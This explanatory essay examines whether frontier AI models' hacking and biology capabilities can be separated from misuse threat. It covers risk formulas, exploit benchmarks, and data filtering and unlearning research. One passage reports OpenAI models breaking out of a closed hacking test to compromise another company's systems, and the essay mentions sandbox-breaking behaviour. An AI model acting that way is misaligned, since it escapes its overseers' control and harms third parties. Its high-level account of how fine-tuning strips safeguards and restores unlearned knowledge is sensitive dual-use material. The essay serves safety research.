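# Can a frontier AI model's capability be separated from the threat it poses, and who should control it?

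## What do capability and threat mean, and where could they be separated?

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can read a program's source code and look for flaws in it. Suppose two people send such a model the same file and, in the same words, ask it to find a flaw that would let an outsider take over the program. One maintains the program and wants to repair it. The other is a thief who wants to get into the computers that run it. The best answer to both requests is the same. Answering both helps the thief, but refusing both leaves the flaw open for the next person who finds it. AI companies, governments and security researchers disagree about whether it is possible to help the maintainer without also helping the thief, and about who should decide.

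### The terms

A model's capability is what a competent person can get it to do when no safeguards interfere. A clumsy user may get a poor answer from a model that could give a good one, so researchers have to work to draw out the most a model can do, a process they call elicitation. Threat is the harm expected from a capability, given who can use it, what they intend and how vulnerable their targets are. Finding flaws is a dual-use skill, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for science that can advance healthcare or energy and can also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

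Training a model produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them as an open-weight model. Anyone can then download them, and nobody can recall the copies. People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a law firm's contracts or stop it from refusing a criminal's requests. A classifier is a separate program that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category.

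Uplift is how much more likely someone is to succeed with the model than with whatever they could use otherwise. It depends on the alternatives as much as on the model. If a free open-weight model next year can find the same flaws as today's best closed model, the closed model will give the thief less uplift, even though its capability has not changed.

### A formula for threat

These terms fit together in a simple sum:

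Threat = the sum, over all actors who can use the model, of (chance of a harmful attempt) × (uplift in the chance of success) × (harm if the attempt succeeds)

This structure is common in risk analysis. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events by the probability that the chain is completed and by the harm that results. It first estimates this risk for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimates what a model adds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a whole product, subtracting the risk that existed before the safeguarded assistant was released from the risk with it on the market.

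An invented example shows how much the users matter. A developer sells one model to two groups of a thousand people each.

| | Checked security staff | Anonymous customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given user attempts a break-in within a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of success without the model | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model | 55% | 25% |
| Uplift | 5 points | 20 points |
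| Harm per successful break-in | $2 million | $2 million |
| Threat per year | $10,000 | $4 million |

The weights are identical in both columns, but the threat differs by a factor of 400. Intent accounts for a factor of 100, and skill accounts for the remaining factor of four because the professionals could already do most of what the model does for them.

The calculation treats the number of attempts and the harm of each as fixed, which understates the harm a model can add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies this kind of calculation to cyberattacks, distinguishes "efficacy uplift" in the chance of success, "volume uplift" in the number of attacks, and "target uplift" in the size and value of the victims within reach. If the anonymous customers make 20 attempts a year with the model where they would have made 10 without it, successes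 rise from 0.5 to 5 a year, and the added harm is $9 million instead of $4 million. If they also move on to victims worth $3 million each, the added harm is $14 million. The formula should therefore subtract the expected harm without the model from the expected harm with it. The simple product is correct only where the model changes nothing except the odds of success.

The word "threat" has a narrower sense elsewhere. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists (FAS), uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which "threat" covers only the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. What FAS calls "risk" is closer to what "threat" means here. FAS cautions that its formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, because attackers adapt to defences and the factors move together. The same is true of the sum above. It is useful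 for showing where an intervention would have an effect, but any dollar figure it produces is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

### Where the two could come apart

On this account, threat is a property of a model, its users and their targets together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the same view in a draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which holds that misuse risk also depends on the motives and resources of malicious actors and on society's defences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a strong conclusion from this in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which likened trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, conceded much of this but held that some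 interventions still belong in the model and others in the system around it. The reply seems right as far as it goes. The fact that threat depends on several things is no reason to leave any of them alone, and the practical question is where someone can separate capability from threat, and what they would lose by doing so.

One place to separate capability from threat is in the model's weights, where a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a finished model forget it. This removes the model's help for both the thief and the maintainer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, warns that removing all the dual-use material in biology or cybersecurity would severely damage a model for legitimate work, and that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore what a model has "unlearned". A developer could instead train separate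 models for separate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this the gold standard but too expensive in practice, and tests a cheaper approximation on models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Separation at the output leaves the capability in the weights and blocks its use. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers. Clymer and colleagues describe a set-up in which one classifier screens every request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and the answer together before the user sees the answer. Classifiers are far cheaper than retraining, and a developer can adjust them from day to day. They give no protection once someone else has the weights, because that person can run the model without them. They also have trouble telling the maintainer from the thief, because the two make requests that look the same.

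Separation by user takes into account who is asking, which the text of a request doesn't reveal. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out such a scheme for security research, in which filters stop most customers from getting, for example, a working demonstration of an exploit, while authorised researchers log in and get the full capability. The maintainer applies for access, and the thief ideally fails the check or never applies. But a thief could steal a researcher's login, and a maintainer who works alone may have no institution to vouch for her. Companies already combine output blocking with checks on users, as Anthropic does with its paired models Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

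The last place to separate capability from threat is outside the model. If software makers patch faster, the anonymous customers in the example might succeed 10% of the time with the model and 2% without it, which would cut the threat from $4 million to $1.6 million with no change to the model or its users. Companies that synthesise DNA can likewise screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures also work against attackers who use someone else's AI or none at all. But they are slow, and a model may be released before they are in place.

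### The misuse-use tradeoff

Each of these measures can also affect honest users. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this the "misuse-use tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) and propose estimating it as the product of two ratios.

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

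Multiplied out, the two give the harm that a restriction prevents, divided by the value that it destroys. Above 1 the restriction does more good than damage, before one counts its running costs and its price in privacy. (One sentence of the paper defines targetedness the other way up; the equation is the version that fits the argument.)

In the example of the anonymous customers, misuse causes $4 million of added harm a year. Suppose the honest majority, the maintainers, get $10 million of value from finding flaws, so that the value ratio is 0.4. A filter that uses only the text of a request cannot distinguish maintainers from thieves if their requests are identical. If it blocks 90% of the thieves' requests, it also blocks 90% of the maintainers', so its targetedness is 1 and the product of the value ratio and targetedness is 0.4. It prevents $3.6 million of harm but destroys $9 million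 of value. An identity check that stops 90% of the thieves and only 10% of the maintainers has a targetedness of 9, which raises the product to 3.6. It prevents the same $3.6 million of harm but destroys only $1 million of value. When requests are identical, a better text classifier cannot raise targetedness, because that requires information from outside the text.

Anderljung and Hazell accept that restrictions on capability are often blunt for this reason. They place such restrictions at the start of a "misuse chain", in which an actor acquires a capability, does harm with it, and then faces a response such as prosecution. Measures later in the chain can draw on more facts, which is why the police mostly punish crimes instead of pre-empting them. A developer often lacks the context to tell whether a question like "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" is harmless. Still,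 they think restricting a capability is more clearly warranted if later measures are insufficient, as with nuclear weapons, which are hard to defend against; if the harm from misuse is large, in absolute terms or relative to the benefits; or if the restriction barely affects legitimate use.

Their example of toxin design illustrates the conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in a drug-discovery model, and within hours it listed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. Such weapons are hard to defend against and cause severe damage, and few drug developers need the most toxic outputs. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest providing access through the developer's servers, filtering outputs above some level of toxicity, and setting up an approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures. The conditions fit flaw-finding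 much less well, because the dangerous output is what honest users want.

The test requires numbers that hardly anyone has. Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harm traceable to AI, so they use structured expert estimates instead. For a rare catastrophe, the value ratio depends almost entirely on such estimates, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about the same restriction.

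### Distance to harm

Developers mostly publish a different kind of number, the score on a benchmark, which is a standardised test of what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities but not for the risks themselves. In a 2026 essay, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates what is missing with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be. The actor reaches the gate by climbing a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some of these rungs and AI supplies some of the missing ones, so the gap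 that remains is what matters.

A benchmark score shows which steps toward a harm a model can supply, but not which steps the actor can already take or whether the missing one is something no model can provide. A perfect explanation of uranium enrichment won't give a novice centrifuges, but it may be all that a state with a nuclear industry needs. Musheno wants evaluators to name the harm and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the model eases, and measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also record which physical obstacles remain and whether the same skill helps defenders.

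Biology provides evidence of a gap between capability and threat. In one study that Musheno cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work found no significant effect of AI on completing the several stages of the task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the uplift from today's models, but it does show that success on paper can far exceed success in the laboratory.

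Computer intrusion requires few physical steps, so a model's test score is a closer guide to how far it can move an actor toward causing harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test of their hacking skills and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models carried out most of the steps themselves, so the formula's list of actors may have to include the model. Musheno's ladder is an analogy and has no units, but it represents the quantity the formula needs, the uplift to a named actor, whereas a benchmark gives an average that isn't tied to any particular actor.

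The developer is the obvious candidate to make these measurements and then decide who gets the model. NIST says a model's initial developer has "the most insight" into its baseline capabilities, and Anderljung and Hazell say the developer is in a "privileged position" to assess its dangers before release, although NIST adds that developers may lack the expertise to judge some kinds of misuse. Neither concludes that the developer should decide alone. The argument for that conclusion has two steps: the party best able to use a model best understands how others could misuse it, and the party that best understands the misuse should control who may use the model.

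## Does dangerous ability come with general ability?

It would matter much less who controls a model if a developer could build one that writes excellent software but doesn't help hackers. Developers could leave out the hacking ability if it is separate from coding ability. The main doubt is that training a model to program better may also make it better at hacking. In that case, every company that improves its model's coding also improves its hacking, whether or not it means to.

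### The origin of Mythos Preview's hacking skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, partly because of how well it could attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces it as a large language model and the company's most capable model to date, though some press reports have described it as built for hacking. Anthropic's team wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do something it should not allow. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the team attributed the skill to broader improvements in reasoning about code and in working without supervision. The same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

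Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, also called the model's ability general-purpose in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, saying it was "not a cyber-specific model". Anthropic's marketing may have added to the confusion. Its November 2026 product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, presents the Mythos line as the company's most capable class of model for cybersecurity and biology research. But according to the same page, Mythos 5.2 and the widely sold Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

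If Anthropic's account is right, it did not build Mythos Preview as a hacking model. But "not explicitly trained" doesn't exclude the bug reports, patches and security write-ups that are in the training data of any model that learns to program from public code. Outsiders can't inspect the training, but they can check whether hacking skill has risen along with other abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for this since 2023. It found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier frontier models, whose hacking skills were already improving quickly. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

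On some tasks, the improvement was large. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. If general training produced this jump, a developer could go from a nearly harmless model to a dangerous one without intending to.

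### From a flaw to a fix or an attack

Entanglement is easiest to understand by following a single flaw. The maintainer and the thief begin with the same work and diverge only later.

| Step | Maintainer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and suspect a flaw | Needs this | Needs this |
| Trigger the flaw | Needs this to confirm that it is real | Needs this |
| Build an exploit | Helps to show how urgent a repair is | Needs this |
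| Write and test a patch | Needs this | Doesn't need this, but can study the published patch |
| Break into a particular network and stay hidden | Only for tests that the owner has authorised | Needs this |
| Steal data or cause damage | Never | The purpose of the work |

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggering a flaw from exploiting it. A proof of concept shows that a bug exists and that an input can reach it, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. An attacker first has to turn the bug into what security researchers call primitives, such as the ability to read or overwrite memory that should be out of reach. He then combines primitives until he can run his own commands.

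ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, measures how far along this path a model gets. It uses 41 flaws, all since patched, in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. A program checks for 16 separate abilities, with no human or AI judge. Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress in building primitives, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox, the walled-off area of memory meant to contain a V8 bug. It exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing, and no other model did this with any of them under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's makers verified the results.

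For a while, then, models could do the first steps, which a maintainer needs most, but not the later steps that a thief needs. A developer who stopped there would have had a model whose capability was partly separated from its threat. The gap closed with the next large general improvement, so it seems to have existed because the later steps are harder. Building an exploit takes a longer chain of correct reasoning about the same code.

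Exploits are also useful to maintainers. A security team with hundreds of suspected flaws has to decide which to repair first, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is serious. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers used a security model to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could chain together to escape the sandbox, and they reported both to Google. Patches can also help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. For this reason, ExploitBench gives the model the patch along with the vulnerable program. In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense, raised the possibility that attackers would use AI to work backwards from patches.

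An attacker's work differs from a maintainer's once the attacker enters somebody else's network. Sulmeyer divides an operation into reconnaissance, gaining access, persisting, moving through the network and producing an effect. He thinks AI might help least with producing the effect and most with persisting, because an intruder has to blend in with normal activity. Even inside the network, an attacker mostly uses what a good network engineer knows, and the work is criminal because the owner hasn't agreed to it.

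### Coding scores beside hacking scores

If dangerous ability comes with general ability, models that are better at ordinary programming should also be better at hacking. Anthropic's November 2026 table allows a small test of this. The coding and robotics scores below come from the Fable models and Opus 5.5 with safeguards on. The security scores come from the Mythos models, and from Opus 5.5 with safeguards off.

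| | Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Rediscovering known flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Attacks in several stages (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Controlling simulated robots (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% |

The three models rank in the same order in every row, as we would expect if the abilities were entangled. But all three come from one laboratory, which also ran the tests, and two unrelated rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six. A shared order also can't show that one skill produces another, because newer models tend to be better at everything. The robotics scores rise in the same order, as do nearly all the others in Anthropic's table, and nobody supposes that moving a robot arm teaches a model to break into computers.

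The sizes of the gains also don't match. From the first column to the second, the coding score rises by 13.1 points and the score for rediscovering flaws by only 3.0. From the second to the third, coding rises by 3.6 points and rediscovery by 8.3. Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, but someone who knew only the coding scores would have expected the larger security gain between the first two columns. The table supports the claim that the two abilities rise together over successive models, but not the stronger claim that a developer can't change one without changing the other.

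According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic limited the 5.2 models' gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the programs that run on AI chips. The company says that performance on these skills stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, while related abilities such as agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job by itself, were unaffected. This is the company's own report, and slowing gains in a narrow skill is far from removing a broad one. Still, it is a reason to doubt that dangerous ability always comes with general ability.

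### Skill or memory?

A model can find a flaw in code through skill, which is the ability to solve a problem that nobody has shown it, or through knowledge, such as having read about that flaw before. Knowledge consists of facts that a person could look up, so a developer could in principle find the documents that contain a dangerous fact and leave them out of the training data. Skill at reasoning about code is harder to remove this way because it comes from an enormous amount of ordinary programming, not from a small set of documents.

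Anthropic's rediscovery test can't fully separate skill from memory, because it covers 1,829 already published vulnerabilities, and a newer model may have read about more of them. The Italian company noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's general model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Harder problems may explain some of the drop, but some of it probably occurred because the model could no longer rely on memory, so scores on old flaws likely overstate how well a model would do on new ones.

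Memorization can't explain everything, however. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move digital money. All 12 attacks became public after the models' training data ended. Given eight tries at each flaw, only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated funds. On ExploitBench, it carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same bug. They had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public description of the technique.

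### What special training adds

OpenAI trains some of its models specifically for hacking, which complicates the idea that dangerous ability simply comes with general ability. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it made by further training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in security work. Comparing the two models therefore nearly isolates what the extra training adds.

The biggest change was in how often the model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, while Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% in the version for approved defenders. Differences in skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up,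 which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. Sol also performed best on ExploitBench in the standard setting, although the gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns. For an earlier pair of models, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber at 85.6% on reproducing known flaws and the general GPT-5.5 at 81.8%.

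GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released to approved customers in November 2026, seems to have gained more. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model beat Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives several of the scores, all from OpenAI's announcement.

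| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in websites (recall) | 40.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
| ExploitGym, exploiting a given flaw | 48.5% | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% |
| RemoteExploitBench | 95% | GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders: refused every task |
| Working exploits for Linux kernel flaws | 948 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 |

The rows use different baselines, and only the first comes close to answering the question. In that row, special training is associated with an 8.3-point gain in recall, the share of existing flaws a model finds, which is about a quarter more than Astra found. The ExploitGym row compares two security models a generation apart. The Linux row combines a new generation with special training, so the fivefold difference doesn't show the effect of either alone. The RemoteExploitBench row measures Astra's refusals, not its skill. OpenAI both sells the model and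 ran the tests, so it had a strong incentive to choose comparisons that favor the new product.

General progress also appears to have contributed a great deal. With OpenAI's cooperation, Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks, tested Astra on challenges that used current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, although neither Astra nor the comparison model solved any in the hardest group.

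AISI found an even sharper contrast in December 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Nobody had planted a route into the network, and the models were told only to recover an administrator's hashed password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, both general-purpose models, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

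AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured their capability, not what a customer could do with them. The network was also easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI had intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These limits affect how far the result applies to real companies, but they also applied to Sol, so they don't explain why the newer general models succeeded where it failed.

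All the results for general models may partly reflect specialized security training, because a company can include security exercises in the training of a model it sells as general-purpose. The evidence best fits a mixed account, in which general training supplies most of the hacking skill, while specialized training improves parts of it and removes the model's tendency to refuse hacking tasks. A developer that gave up specialized training would still have a model that could hack, though somewhat less well, and its next general model might make up the difference.

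### Biology

Biology differs from hacking in two ways. First, some of the danger lies in rare facts, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, which appear in a few specialist papers. A model can't reliably deduce a fact that someone learned by experiment. Second, somebody has to do the work by hand, with living material that may die or become contaminated. A program runs or gives an error within seconds, so a model can try again hundreds of times, but a novice may lose several days to a failed cell culture and not know which step went wrong.

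Part of biology does follow the same pattern as programming. Anthropic's table includes a test of designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is a common task in drug research. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 85.1%, the same order as in coding. Design on a computer may therefore improve with general ability even where laboratory work doesn't, although the evidence comes from the same three models from the same company.

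The best evidence on laboratory work comes from the randomised trial that the CSIS essay cites, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt a sequence of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Each group had about 76 people. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

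A standard calculation from those small counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The result is therefore consistent with anything from the AI cutting the novices' chance of success by four-fifths to nearly tripling it. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%. The result does count against a very large effect, such as one that let most novices finish, because that would have been obvious even with 153 people.

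The stronger models of late 2026 might also do better than those in the trial, for instance by diagnosing a failed step from a photograph or noticing an error before it ruins a week's work, but the novice would still have to do the physical work. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training and lack only a specialist fact. A model could help them much more than it helps novices.

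### How the answer differs by domain

The ability to attack software is mostly general programming skill. Most of the steps in an attack are also steps in maintaining software, and models without special security training can now do many of them. Attackers also face almost no physical obstacles. Anyone who wants a model that programs very well should expect it to be able to attack software, unless someone shows that developers can remove that ability without losing the programming skill.

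Industrial systems such as power plants lie somewhere between software and biology. Their unusual equipment was once a barrier to attackers without specialist knowledge. In a test by OpenAI and its partner Dragos, a company that protects such systems, one of OpenAI's security models received almost no information about a mock power plant. It identified the industrial equipment on the network and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. Because this was a security model, the test did not measure general ability alone, but the result suggests that skill can make up for missing knowledge when a model can examine the system itself.

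Physical effects are harder to produce. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan recalled that Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by hand in 2015 and tried again a year later with an automated attack, which cut the power for only about an hour. Physical obstacles matter more in biology, and so does knowledge that a model can't get by examining a program. A developer that wants to remove the danger from a model's weights therefore has more options in biology, since it can look for particular papers and facts to leave out of the training data.

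## Can dangerous ability be kept out of a model's weights?

Refusals and classifiers stop working once someone else holds a model's weights. If the weights didn't contain the dangerous ability, that person would have no way to unlock it. A developer can try to achieve this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, by training a finished model to forget that material, or by confining what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can switch off.

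These methods act at different points in training. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which is the direction to change the weights to reduce the loss, and adjusts them slightly that way. Because the models in most of the experiments below are too small to do anything dangerous, the loss on specialist text is used as a stand-in for dangerous ability.

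### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model that knows ordinary biology but not the virology and laboratory methods closest to bioweapons work. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them. A small classifier could then read the rest and remove those that were too close to the subject. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. As a precaution, the team skipped the classifier in the main phase of training and removed every document the keywords had caught, which was 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier only in a short final phase for one version of the model.

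The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the filter. They tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team built harder versions, including one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

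The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores stayed low, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier defences. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, not aimed at biology, also undid the rival defence in the study but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

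Ten thousand steps is still a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think suitable training text may be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP questions and data, which are a harmless proxy, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That would hold back a lone amateur much more than a state laboratory, which has its own experts and papers.

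Filtering was clearly weaker when the prompt supplied the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and apply facts they hadn't learned in training. The team could block this by adding circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

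O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool gives limited uplift in such cases, because the attacker could search for the same page. That seems too optimistic for a frontier model, which could find twenty scattered papers, reconcile them and explain the result to someone who couldn't have followed any of them. Developers who keep their weights private could make use of the weakness by training one model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted researcher is using it.

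Filtering may also work only for some kinds of danger. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the effect of filtering depends on whether the danger comes from knowledge or propensity. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing them keeps the model from learning it. But a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular documents, and neither does skill at reasoning about code.

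### The cost of imperfect labels

A filter can remove harmless documents and let dangerous ones through. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed over 8% of the training data and caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall). Only 44% of the documents it removed were hazardous (its precision), and the other 56% were harmless.

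*Deep Ignorance* reports the 8.42% figure for the keyword list alone, so the three numbers may not all describe the same filter. The following example applies all three to 10,000 documents.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 370 | 472 |
| Kept | 8 | 9,150 |

The filter removes about 5% of the harmless documents, 472 in all. These come mostly from the biology and medicine that a vaccine researcher would want the model to know, because the filter catches harmless documents that use the vocabulary of virology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage on their general tests, though they allow that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

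At the same rate, the eight that slip through would become about 76,000 in a training set of 100 million documents. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If accidentally leaked documents work the same way, a larger model needs a more accurate filter to keep out the same knowledge.

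A developer can reduce the first kind of mistake by removing words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. To prevent this with a document filter, a developer would have to remove every English page that quotes some French.

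Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject the model should still learn. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, to help label individual tokens as medical or not. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes little compute to run, and ran it over the training data. In one variant, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank placeholder.

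The experiments used models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, blanking out tokens raised the loss on medical text to a level that an ordinary model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents raised it only to the level an ordinary model would reach with about 1/30. The model with blanked tokens scored at chance on two medical exams, and its free-form answers to health questions were a tenth as likely to be correct. Its scores on biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

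This is the best evidence so far that a developer can remove one subject from a model and keep a related one. But medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, while the dangerous part of virology is small and differs from the useful part more in purpose than in words.

### Why unlearned abilities return

Filtering requires a developer to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run, whereas unlearning would let the developer decide afterwards. The developer starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to increase its loss on the first collection while training it as usual on the second. Another method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the text to forget and keeps that activity steady when it processes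 the text to keep.

A model can stop showing an ability without losing it. Pretraining spreads what a model learns across many weights that also serve other purposes. Unlearning is a short round of training that changes the weights only slightly. The easiest way to raise the model's loss on a subject is to interfere with how it uses its knowledge, which leaves most of that knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, call such a change a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. A little fine-tuning on the forgotten subject removes the wrapper.

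Shilov and colleagues measured how little fine-tuning it takes to reverse unlearning. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used RMU to make it forget biology. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology, its loss was back to that of a model that had never unlearned anything. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens, well over half of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the whole training set. The unlearned model's faster recovery suggests that much of its knowledge of biology was still in the weights.

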